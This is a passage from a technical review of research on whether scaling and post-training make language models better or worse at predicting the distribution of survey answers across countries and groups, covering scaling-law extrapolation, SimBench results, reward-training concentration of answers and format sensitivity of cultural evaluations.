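They are optimistic about Myanmar, estimating that its divergence would approach zero "with as little as 83 times the compute". They divide 0.48, the best result among the 35 models, by the slope of 0.25. This gives 1.92 tenfold increases in compute, and 10^1.92 is about 83.

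This treats the slope as the amount by which the divergence falls with each tenfold increase in compute, which would give a straight line on a graph where only compute is on a logarithmic scale. But the stated scaling law uses the logarithm of both quantities, so it is a power law. With a slope of −0.25, each tenfold increase multiplies the divergence by 10^−0.25, or about 0.56. The divergence therefore falls by a smaller amount each time and never reaches zero.

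| Compute, relative to the starting model | Divergence on a straight line | Divergence under a power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | −0.27 | 0.09 |

The researchers describe the improvement as "log-linear", which can mean either a straight line or a power law. If −0.25 is the slope of a straight line, the arithmetic is right, but the line can't continue for long because KL divergence is never negative. If −0.25 is the exponent of a power law, 83 times the compute leaves a third of the original divergence, and reaching 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute.

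A good fit within the tested range is only weak evidence for which equation is right. Suppose a straight line (on a log scale of compute) and a power law both start at a divergence of 1.0 and fall to 0.5 over a hundredfold increase in compute. Within that range they differ by at most about 0.04, which would be hard to see in noisy data. After another hundredfold increase, the straight line reaches zero while the power law is still at 0.25. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) likewise warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research, that the choice of equation can change a study's conclusions.

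Under either form, improvement has to level off. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in their 2020 paper on scaling laws, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that performance must flatten before the error reaches zero. They were writing about predicting text, which is never fully predictable. KL divergence subtracts the unpredictability of individual answers, so a perfect model could in principle score zero. In this test it would not, because the human distributions are estimates from small groups. If n people answer a question with k options, a model that matched the group's true distribution exactly would still have an expected divergence of roughly (k − 1)/(2n), using natural logarithms. For 30 people that is 0.05 with four options and 0.15 with ten, and it would be lower for larger groups.

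The estimate also combines results from two sets of models. The slope comes from training runs of 10^18 to 10^20 operations, while the starting point of 0.48 comes from different, generally much larger models. The calculation assumes that the slope is still −0.25 at the larger scale, but the 35 models give some reason to doubt that. If the divergence kept falling by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in compute, two models a hundredfold apart would differ by 0.5, which is more than the 0.48 that remains. More capable models usually took more compute to train, so if the slope held, they should be clearly better at predicting the answers of people in Myanmar, but they are barely better. Differences in training text may hide the trend, or the trend may slow down at larger scale.

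Ziems and colleagues ask readers to treat such extrapolations as rough indications of size. To support extrapolating, they cite a case in which scaling laws predicted the error of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2 percent, 300 times beyond the largest run used to fit them. This is good evidence for extrapolating within one carefully controlled series, but much weaker evidence for taking the slope from one set of models and the starting point from another.

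### Groups that improve at different rates

*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) had argued that scaling laws fitted to average performance can hide poor results for particular communities. Held and colleagues turned this concern into something measurable. They divide a group's error by the error of a baseline group, then fit a power law directly to the way this ratio changes with compute:

G(C) = E_group / E_baseline = γ C^Δβ

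Here E is each group's error, γ is the initial ratio between those errors, and Δβ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the other group's. If Δβ is positive, the other group improves more slowly and falls further behind in relative terms, and if it is negative, that group catches up.

A group can fall behind by this measure even as the absolute gap shrinks. Suppose the baseline group's error falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the other group's from 0.60 to 0.36. The difference narrows from 0.20 to 0.16, but the ratio grows from 1.5 to 1.8. Whether scale has made the errors more equal depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters for the application.

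In one case study, Held and colleagues measured how well models predict written English from different countries, using the International Corpus of English, which contains texts by people with at least a high-school education. They did not test opinions in any of their case studies. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, including the one behind the survey results. All the varieties became easier to predict as compute increased, but at different rates. With each tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5 percent on American English, and Singaporean English stayed about level with it. Nigerian English fell behind by a further 0.3 to 0.8 percent and Sri Lankan English by 0.5 to 0.9 percent.

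Across ten varieties, these rates correlated with the number of English speakers a country had online when the corpus was compiled (0.82 to 0.84, depending on the training text). The number of speakers is a better test than the count of city names of the idea that scale favors well-represented populations, because it predicts the rate of improvement itself. It had no clear relation to how far behind a variety started. On one collection of training text, Nigerian and Singaporean English began within one percentage point of each other, but by 10^20 operations Singaporean English was about 2 percent behind American English and Nigerian English about 5 percent, a difference that tests of small models alone would have missed.

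The divergence came from model size. When Held and colleagues enlarged the network but kept the amount of training text fixed, the gaps between countries shifted much as they had before. When they kept the network's size fixed and trained it on more text, all the varieties improved together and the gaps stayed the same. The second result comes from a single very small network of 40 million parameters, which may have lacked the capacity to learn rarer varieties from any amount of text.

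Academic knowledge followed a different pattern. On the collection with the most scholarly writing, the models were 29 percent worse at humanities questions than at science questions at the lowest level of compute, but within 5 percent at the highest. Predicting survey answers could follow either pattern. Under-represented countries may catch up if the task mostly requires knowing facts about a country, but they may fall further behind if it requires having read a lot of writing by the country's own people. The gaps between varieties of English also changed slowly. Even at 0.9 percent per tenfold increase in compute, a thousandfold increase would put Sri Lankan English less than 3 percent further behind.

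Both studies tested only base models. Ziems and colleagues left out post-trained models partly because post-training tends to narrow the range of answers, as Ziaei found with Tulu 3, and *SimBench* describes a tradeoff between instruction tuning and simulating people. They do not expect base-model training compute alone to predict how well frontier reasoning models or models that search for information will simulate people. The largest model they tested, Llama 2 70B, dates from 2023. A developer could train a larger base model that predicts survey answers more accurately, then lose some of that accuracy in post-training, which narrows the answers and adds cultural content. Neither study measured the net effect of scaling and post-training.

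## SimBench: model size against instruction tuning

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, ICLR 2026) covers both base and post-trained models, unlike the study by Ziems and colleagues. Its 45 models range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. For four families, the researchers tested base models and their post-trained versions at several sizes. They call the difference instruction tuning, but the tuned models have usually also gone through preference or reinforcement learning.

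### One score for twenty datasets

SimBench combines 20 existing datasets, with answers from people in more than 130 countries. Some are opinion surveys, including OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and regional surveys of Africa, Latin America and Europe. Others contain gambles, moral dilemmas, personality tests, jokes to rate and general-knowledge questions. The researchers turned everything into multiple-choice questions in English. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 test cases about everyone who answered a dataset's questions. The other part has 6,343 cases from five large surveys, and each prompt names a group, such as people aged 30 to 49. Nearly three quarters of the cases across both parts come from opinion surveys.

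SimBench covers many countries, but unevenly. Of the 12,352 cases that the researchers could assign to a country, 2,664 concern the United States, 60 Nigeria, 16 Egypt and 2 Myanmar. The researchers give no scores by country, so the results show how well models predict people in general but not which cultures they predict badly.

The score compares a model's answer shares Q with the human shares P, using the distance from P to a uniform distribution U, which gives every option the same share:

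S = 100 × [1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)]

A model scores 100 if it matches the distribution of people's answers exactly, 0 if it does no better than giving every option an equal share, and below 0 if it does worse. Suppose people split 10, 30, 40 and 20 percent across four options. The total variation distance between this split and equal shares of 25 percent is 0.20. A model at a distance of 0.12 has 40 percent less error than that, so it scores 40.

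The formula is undefined when people split evenly, because its denominator, TV(P, U), is then zero. SimBench therefore divides by the average of TV(P, U) over the dataset. As a result, a prediction of equal shares no longer scores 0 on every question, but 100 where people split evenly and usually less than 0 where everybody agrees.

### Size helps post-trained models most

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored highest, at 40.80. About a fifth of its answers would have to change to match people's. Most of the models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. The table gives the scores for the four families, including Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2.

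| Family | Parameters | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| | 7 billion | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| | 14 billion | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| | 32 billion | 12.27 | 23.76 |
| | 72 billion | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| | 70 billion | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| | 405 billion | – | 28.40 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | −0.65 | −1.91 |
| | 12 billion | 7.66 | 18.62 |
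| | 27 billion | 5.53 | 18.33 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 2.56 | −21.36 |
| | 13 billion | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| | 32 billion | 15.90 | 18.32 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in size adds roughly the same number of points. This fits some model families better than others. Post-trained Qwen2.5 gains almost 40 points from 3 to 72 billion parameters, but 33 of them come between 3 and 14 billion, which is only about half the doublings. The base versions gain only 4.5 points over the whole range. In each family, the post-trained model scores lower than the base model at the smallest size and higher at the largest. It overtakes the base model somewhere between 7 and 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, and only above 13 billion in OLMo 2.

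Gemma 3 stops improving at 12 billion parameters, and base Llama 3.1 does worse at 70 billion than at 8 billion. The Llama drop may come from how the researchers stored the 70-billion-parameter base model's weights. To save memory, they used 4 bits per number, compared with 8 for smaller models. When they tested 4-bit storage on the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama, the distance from people's answers rose from 0.262 to 0.272. That is equivalent to losing about three points, as much as the drop between the two base models.

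Across eight models, the score correlated strongly with MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning (0.94), and much less with competition mathematics (0.48), so broad knowledge seems to help more than mathematical skill. But a larger model is not always better at simulating people. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 50.36 at simulating these attitudes and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 60.96. Both are post-trained products, so they may differ in training as well as size.

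Models can also use more compute by reasoning before they answer, but this made little difference on *SimBench*. More reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.77 to 28.99 and lowered Claude's from 40.80 to 39.46. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score from 34.55 to 33.11, and the same instruction left DeepSeek-V3's almost unchanged. The researchers suspect that deliberation makes the predictions too rational, since people often answer surveys from a quick impression. More reasoning also did not help GPT-5 on security and privacy attitudes, where it scored 60.02 with minimal reasoning and 59.07 with medium reasoning.

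### Naming a group

The average score does not show whether a model adapts to the group in the prompt. To look at this, the researchers took questions on which demographic groups differ most and compared the five best models' scores for a specific group with their scores for the general population. All five did worse on the groups, by 1.27 to 4.61 points. (Claude counts twice, with and without reasoning.) The loss depended heavily on the attribute:

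| Attribute in the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| How religious people are | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

Models evidently predict the answers of very religious or very secular people less accurately than those of the population as a whole, but this doesn't mean that they steer badly. Suppose 50 percent of a population and 80 percent of its most religious members agree with a statement, and a model predicts 50 percent for the population and 70 percent for the religious group. Its error grows from 0 to 0.10, which counts as a loss. But if the model had repeated its general answer for the religious group, the error would have been 0.30. To measure steerability, the researchers would have to compare both of the model's answers with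 the same group's responses.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, made a similar comparison for individuals. They gave models transcripts of psychology experiments with and without facts about the participant, such as age, gender, nationality and education. The facts hardly changed how well the models predicted that person's choices, with an effect of at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. But many of these experiments test memory, word recognition or gambling, where nationality may matter much less than for opinions about religion.

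### Where people agree and where they disagree

*SimBench* mainly finds that the effect of post-training depends on how much people disagree. It measures disagreement by normalized entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum for that number of options, so an even split always equals 1. It sorts the questions into bins by this measure and, for each bin, averages the change in score from base to post-trained model across 13 pairs.

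Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew (the correlation was −0.942) and disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8. Above that level, the base models were better predictors on average. A yes-or-no question reaches 0.8 when people split 76 to 24, and a question with four options reaches it when they split, for example, 55, 25, 15 and 5 percent.

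The correlation is so close to −1 partly because it is computed from averages over many questions. Individual predictions vary much more. A regression on the dataset, the model and the level of human disagreement explained only 17 percent of the variation in total variation distance.

The base models' advantage on divided questions may also have little to do with knowing what people disagree about. As on OpinionQA, giving every answer an equal share does well on such questions without any knowledge of people's opinions. No ordinary base model scored above 16 overall, so on average they did only a little better than equal shares. Some of the questions on which people agree may test general knowledge, such as whether Emily Dickinson is a famous poet, and a model can predict people's answers to those by knowing the correct one.

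There is better evidence that post-trained models are too confident. In the regression, their distance from people's answers was 0.10 higher when people were evenly split than when they all agreed, while the base models' distance was 0.25 lower. Post-training also lowered the normalized entropy of the models' predictions by 0.11.

To estimate the effect of this entropy loss, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that works through an intermediate variable and a remainder. They estimated that one unit of normalized entropy in a model's predictions adds 15.60 points to its score, so a reduction of 0.11 lowers the score by about 1.7 points (1.74 before rounding). The rest of post-training's effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute mainly to better instruction following, so the net gain was 4.72 points.

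The estimate assumes that a change in entropy affects the score equally on every question. But the trade-off suggests that lower entropy helps where people agree and hurts where they don't. The loss on divided questions is therefore probably larger than the 1.74-point average, and those are the questions where homogenization within a group matters.

### Why reward training concentrates answers

Hu and colleagues explain the trade-off by the mathematics of reward training. Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before this training and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that maximize

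Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the new model from the old one, and β sets how heavily the training penalizes that change. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a constant λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1:

r(y) − β ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

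π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

The tuned model's odds of giving answer A over answer B are therefore the base model's odds multiplied by exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β). Suppose the base model gives A 55 percent and B 45 percent, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and β is 0.25. The odds rise from 1.22 to 1.22 × e⁴, or about 66.7, so A's share becomes 98.5 percent. Entropy falls from 0.99 bits to 0.11. The table shows A's share for other values.

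| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 59.9% | 73.1% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |

If the two answers get exactly the same reward, their shares don't change, but human feedback rarely produces an exact tie. Developers commonly fit the reward so that the gap between two answers equals the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 55 percent of raters prefer A, the gap is about 0.2, and with β at 0.1, A becomes about 90 percent of the model's answers.

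By the same formula, this would damage steering if the reward ignored the country named in the prompt. Suppose the base model gives A a probability of only 20 percent for that country. If the reward still favors A by 1, and β is 0.25, the trained model gives A 93 percent. The model can represent that country only if the reward depends on the prompt and is higher for answers that fit the country.

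Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested what happens when training always rewards one side. They used questions about everyday decisions with two possible actions, each expressing one end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward each end. The models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions. They also became worse at answering from the other side when prompted to, even on work and family, which the training had left out. They lost more of this ability when the penalty for departing from the original model was weaker.

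In most of the failures, the models could no longer identify which action matched the requested value. The researchers then trained the Llama models only to recognize the matching action. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while the default mostly stayed the same. A model can therefore have a fixed default and still be steerable, even if one-sided training produces both a fixed default and a loss of steerability. The experiment shows that these effects can happen, but not how much they happen in ordinary products, because commercial post-training mixes many goals and rarely pushes this hard in one direction.

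Dierking and colleagues also propose a second penalty, for departing from a chosen mix of perspectives. The result is a weighted geometric average of the chosen mix and the mix that reward training alone would produce. In the example above, with a target of 55 to 45 and equal weights, A's share would be 90 percent instead of 98.5 percent. In a preliminary test with two settings, the method moved a model's mix of views closer to the target on one dimension while reward training pushed the mix to one side on another dimension.

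### Token probabilities against stated percentages

The formula describes how often a model gives each answer. *SimBench* measures this only for base models, using the probabilities of the option letters. The researchers asked post-trained models to state a distribution instead. A statement that 55 percent would choose A is a single answer, and reward training could make such statements more or less accurate. The derivation therefore doesn't directly explain the trade-off that *SimBench* reports.

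SimBench used two methods for a good reason. When post-trained models were also scored from their token probabilities, every model did much worse than it had with stated percentages, and many fell far below 0. (A later section discusses why the two methods differ.) The apparent effect of post-training therefore depends on the method. Post-training greatly lowers scores based on token probabilities, but large models that can state percentages score higher than their base versions. The 6.46-point gain in the mediation analysis includes the effect of switching methods as well as any real improvement in predicting people.

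The switch may also exaggerate the effect of size. A small post-trained model might represent how people answer fairly well but be unable to express it in percentages. Scores would then jump once models were large enough to do so, as Qwen2.5's did between 3 and 14 billion parameters. A fairer design would also ask base models for percentages. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) does this, averaging several completions from each base model because their output is less stable.

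Binz and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring both kinds of model on the probability they gave to people's actual choices. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Nearly every post-trained model predicted people less well than its base model. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Among Qwen models, the drop from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

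After post-training, models' first choices matched people's choices less often. Overconfidence can't be the only cause, because merely making a model more confident in its first choice wouldn't change that choice. This drop is stronger evidence than the comparison in *SimBench* that post-training itself makes models less like people. However, the experiments mostly don't concern cultural opinions, and they don't show whether a post-trained model could state a group's answer shares accurately.

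### Which stage of post-training does it?

The Allen Institute publishes a version of OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training, and *SimBench* includes these versions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) follows instruction tuning and trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. It optimizes the same objective as the reward formula, but without a separate reward model. The final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

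| Parameters | Base | Instruction tuning | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32 billion | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

The last three columns all come from stated percentages, so they can be compared with each other. DPO raised the score by 30 points at 13 billion parameters and by 8.5 at 32 billion, but lowered the smallest model's score by 8. The final stage changed little. Even if preference training narrows the range of answers, it evidently doesn't stop larger models from learning to state more accurate percentages.

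To find where the narrowing starts, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 responses to each prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 and measured how much they differed in meaning. One version, which learned to reason from examples written by two other models, lost 62 percent of the base model's variety during instruction tuning and almost nothing afterward. Another, which learned from more varied examples, lost 38 percent by the end of instruction tuning and another 23 at the DPO stage. Both ended with about a third of the original variety.

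Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of their variety. Their rewards were mostly for mathematics, code and following instructions, which do little to favor one opinion over another. This fits the formula, in which only differences in reward change the shares. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the reasoning models from reasoning, the variety did not return, so the narrowing came from training rather than reasoning itself.

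In other comparisons too, much of the narrowing comes before any preference training. Ziaei found that instruction tuning alone halved the spread of a Llama model's survey answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that instruction tuning reduced first-token entropy from 3.625 to 2.818 in a test based on Mistral 7B. However, the share of narrowing that comes from each stage can change with model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step, in stories written by OLMo 2. Instruction tuning reduced it by 42.3 percent at 7 billion parameters but by only 14.9 percent at 13 billion, where DPO reduced it by 25.6 percent.

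Instruction tuning may partly expose preferences that the base model already has. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, 30 of which showed how to write a metaphor. None dealt with time or mentioned a river, but the model still often compared time to a river. When they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and used a river in 48 percent of its metaphors. The model adopted an implausible comparison only when the training examples included five to seven copies of it. If opinions work the same way, more varied instruction examples would not be enough to restore lost variety.

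### Training on what people chose

Further training can also make a model better at representing disagreement. In earlier work, Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of psychology experiments. Centaur minimizes its error in training by matching how often participants make each choice, so if 55 percent choose A, it does best by giving A a probability of 55 percent. A model trained on one ideal response per prompt does best by giving that response a probability of 100 percent.

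On *SimBench*, Centaur scored 8.54, compared with 1.21 for its base model and 16.56 for the ordinary post-trained version. Minitaur, its 8-billion-parameter counterpart, scored 14.50, compared with 4.12 for its base model and −0.15 for the ordinary version. Both specialized models did better as human disagreement grew, while the ordinary versions did worse. The comparison with the base models is sounder than the one with the ordinary versions because the researchers read the specialized and base models' answers in the same way. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur also predicted people's behavior better, by 0.28 standard deviations, in experiments unlike those it had trained on.

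The published *SimBench* scores only cover models up to spring 2025, and tests of newer models on related tasks give conflicting results. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) had models play the user in conversations about coding and writing. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users. The largest Qwen3.5 model, with 122 billion parameters, did best in its family, but the smaller ones did not improve steadily with size.

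*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) found the reverse when models simulated 4,277 participants in 15 social science studies. The average error in effect size was 0.80 for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 and 1.25 to 3.90 for three frontier models. Chiron, a version of that Qwen model trained further on human behavior, best matched the spread of people's answers. In one study, each frontier model gave the same answer for every simulated participant within a condition.

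## Larger models of the same family and local values

*SimBench* scores rose with size in post-trained models, but its questions are all in English and it reports no scores by country. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked whether models that are better at a language are also closer to its speakers' values. They compared nine post-trained models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Three are Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, three are OLMo 2 models with 7 to 32 billion, and three are successive OpenAI products, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

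### Ten imagined interviews

Most of the survey tests described earlier named a country in the prompt. Rystrøm and colleagues left the country out because real users rarely mention their nationality. They described a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, such as abortion or trust in the press, and asked the model for brief, plausible summaries of the interviews. Only the language of the prompt indicated where these citizens lived. For each model and language, they used 300 prompts that varied the wording of the instructions and the topic, and got 111 to 299 usable responses.

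GPT-4.1 mini then labeled each imagined citizen as for, against or neither. A model's score for a topic is the share in favor among those labeled for or against, so seven for, one against and two neither gives 7/8, or 0.875. The researchers labeled 200 statements by hand, and GPT-4.1 mini's labels matched theirs 91 percent of the time. They calculated the same share for real people from the joint data of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

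Their measure of alignment is the Spearman correlation between the model's scores and a population's scores across topics, which depends only on how the topics rank. If 55, 60 and 70 percent of a population support three policies, a model that gives 5, 50 and 99 percent has a perfect correlation, although it badly misstates how much people disagree. The measure therefore can't detect homogenization within a country.

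A high correlation is also weak evidence that a model has learned about a particular culture. The countries' own scores mostly correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95, because many topics rank similarly in all of them. A model could match Danish opinion fairly well if it had learned only which views are popular in most countries.

### Language ability and alignment

The researchers measured language ability by averaging each model's results on three or four benchmarks per language. They then used regression to estimate how alignment changes with this ability in each model family. For Gemma, the relation was positive and statistically significant in all four languages. The table gives the coefficients for the other two families.

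| Language | OLMo 2 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.44 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Dutch | 0.29 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| English | 0.07 (not significant) | −0.24 |
| Portuguese | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.30 |

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that understanding a language better may help a model follow the instructions only up to a threshold. Beyond it, other influences would dominate, such as the preferences of developers and of the people who rate the model's responses.

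The benchmark results fit this idea. In an earlier version of the study, Rystrøm and colleagues list average Danish scores of 30, 61 and 66 percent for the three Gemma models and 67, 74 and 74 percent for the three OpenAI products. The lowest OpenAI score is about the same as the highest Gemma score, and the OpenAI scores differ so little that any trend in Danish would be hard to see. The OpenAI products' English scores range from 60 to 88 percent, so a narrow range can't explain the negative result in English. But two of the four English benchmarks test school mathematics and programming, which have little to do with knowing a language or a culture.

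The earlier version proposed the Qwen2.5 family as a further test of the threshold. Liu and colleagues scored that family differently, but their results also level off. When no country was named, the scores for China and Germany hardly changed between 14 and 72 billion parameters.

Gemma comes closest to a scaling experiment in this study, but its models differ in training method as well as size. Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models to imitate a more capable model and trained the largest in the ordinary way. Each family also has only three models. A small p-value means that the differences between those three are unlikely to be sampling noise, but a fourth model might still not follow the trend.

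### Consistent answers correlate better

Larger models might also score higher simply because their answers are less random. To check this, Rystrøm and colleagues measured self-consistency, the correlation between a model's scores across repeated questioning on the same topics. Resampling the human survey respondents gave equivalent figures between 0.66 and 0.84. The models' figures were generally lower, especially outside English.

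Random variation weakens any correlation. If the human scores contain no error, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(self-consistency)

Suppose two models each have a true correlation of 0.8 with Danish opinion. If the first has a self-consistency of 0.4, its measured correlation would be 0.51. If the second has a self-consistency of 0.7, its measured correlation would be 0.67. The second model would look much better aligned even though its average views are no closer to those of Danes.

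In the regression, alignment rose by 0.04 to 0.07, depending on the language, for each 0.1 increase in self-consistency. The earlier version concludes that self-consistency predicts alignment better than language ability does. The two coefficients are hard to compare because they measure different things, and some of the effect of self-consistency follows from the formula alone. But the finding is a good reason to distrust studies that report rising alignment without measuring consistency, since *Polyglots or Multitudes?* found that larger instruction-tuned models answer more consistently.

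The coefficients in the table adjust for self-consistency, so they compare models as if all were equally consistent. This is the right comparison for testing whether a model's average views move closer to a population's, but it may understate the benefit to users, who would also gain from a larger model's steadier answers.

### American values or local ones

A better test of local knowledge is whether a model's answers match local opinion more closely than American opinion. Rystrøm and colleagues call a model US-centric in a language if its answers correlate more with American values than with those of countries where people natively speak it. For English, this means comparing the United States with countries such as Britain and Kenya.

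All nine models were US-centric in English and Portuguese, but only one was US-centric in Danish and none were in Dutch. The researchers think this is because most Danish and Dutch text comes from one country, while English and Portuguese text mixes several cultures. They chose Danish and Dutch partly to find out where a model's values come from. Text in these languages should teach a model local values, while post-training, mostly in English, should push it toward American ones. The result suggests that the text matters more than post-training.

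US-centric bias did not change consistently or significantly from one model to the next in any family. So although the more capable Gemma models matched people's values better, there is no good evidence that they moved toward local values in particular. They may mostly have learned which views are popular in both the United States and the local countries.

The earlier version reported very different results for the same OpenAI and Gemma models:

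| | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI coefficient, English | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| OpenAI coefficient, Dutch | −0.19 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| US-centric models, Portuguese | 0 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| US-centric models, Dutch | 5 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| US-centric models, Danish | 3 of 6 | 1 of 9 |
| US-centric models, English | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |

Between the versions, the researchers added OLMo 2, replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.1 mini as the model that labels the answers, and gave the labeler example statements for each side. The highest alignment scores rose from about 0.4 to about 0.7. Six models that were not US-centric in Portuguese in the earlier version were US-centric in the later one. Adding a model family can't explain this, and the change of labeler is a likely cause. The Dutch result, which supported the explanation based on training text, is therefore fragile.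 Gemma's improvement in all four languages and the US-centric bias in English appear in both versions.

### How much the format matters

Reversals like these support a broader objection from Khan and colleagues, who had found that reordering the options can change a model's survey answers by more than countries typically differ. They also tested a practical task. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for jobs to express opposite ends of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. Five leading models then judged 100 pairs of letters for each dimension. The researchers kept the letters the same and changed only how they asked for the judgment:

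| What changed | Smallest effect across dimensions | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of points on the rating scale | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Role (hiring manager, applicant or career coach) | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 0.02 | 0.77 |

The sizes of the differences in the second and fourth rows are only rough. Khan and colleagues' formula for these comparisons multiplies each condition's average rating by its share of the ratings, then subtracts one result from the other. If one condition had three quarters of the ratings and both averaged 0.6, the formula would give a difference of 0.3 even though the averages are equal. Their significance tests are more reliable because the tests shuffle the ratings while keeping the group sizes fixed.

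Some apparent defaults exist only because of the question format. GPT-4o favored some countries over others when it had to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another. Given a "no preference" option, it chose that option for every pair.

Khan and colleagues also argue that prompts can't reliably steer models. They told the models to answer 180 questions as a typical person from each of 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. The ratio fell to 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimized using people's answers to half of the questions.

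The ratio can exceed 1 even when steering works, because a single answer on a four-point scale, converted to run from 0 to 1, can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, whereas a country's average can fall anywhere in that range. Two countries that average 0.45 and 0.55 are 0.10 apart, but the closest possible answer to each is 0.12 away. This limit can't explain a ratio of 6.14, but it might explain a good part of 1.94. The large drop between the two prompts suggests that a poor prompt can make a model look much less steerable than it is.

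Instability can even be desirable. *Repertoires, Not Scores* argues that culturally competent people also adapt to context, for example by making requests differently in different situations. It proposes measuring how much a model's preferences shift between meaningfully different contexts, then dividing that by how much they shift when only incidental details change. If preferences shift by 0.30 between contexts and by 0.10 when a prompt is reworded, the ratio is 3, which suggests real adaptation. A ratio near 1 would mean the model responds about as much to wording as to context. This argument doesn't justify shifts caused by the order of the options, which should make no difference.

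Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid. Rystrøm and colleagues partly answer the objection by averaging over many wordings and adjusting for consistency, but they tested only one basic format, the imagined interviews. Gemma's trend is more credible than any single cultural score because the format was the same for every model and the trend held in four languages and with two labelers. Khan and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes, so their results don't show whether larger models are less sensitive to format.

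### Which countries resemble each other

Another approach avoids opinions. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that AI systems need both knowledge of particular cultures and "meta-cultural competence", which helps them deal with cultures they know little about. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests eight models for this competence across 170 countries and nine subjects, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency.

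For each subject, the researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability it gives each possible answer. They then compare these distributions to see which countries the model treats as similar. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi university where Saha and colleagues work, explains the two measures that summarize this comparison. Effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns among the countries. The spectral gap ratio is high when the countries' distributions largely agree and low when they don't.

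Both come from the eigenvalues of a matrix that lists how similar each country is to every other. Each eigenvalue λᵢ measures the strength of one independent pattern. The usual definition of effective rank is

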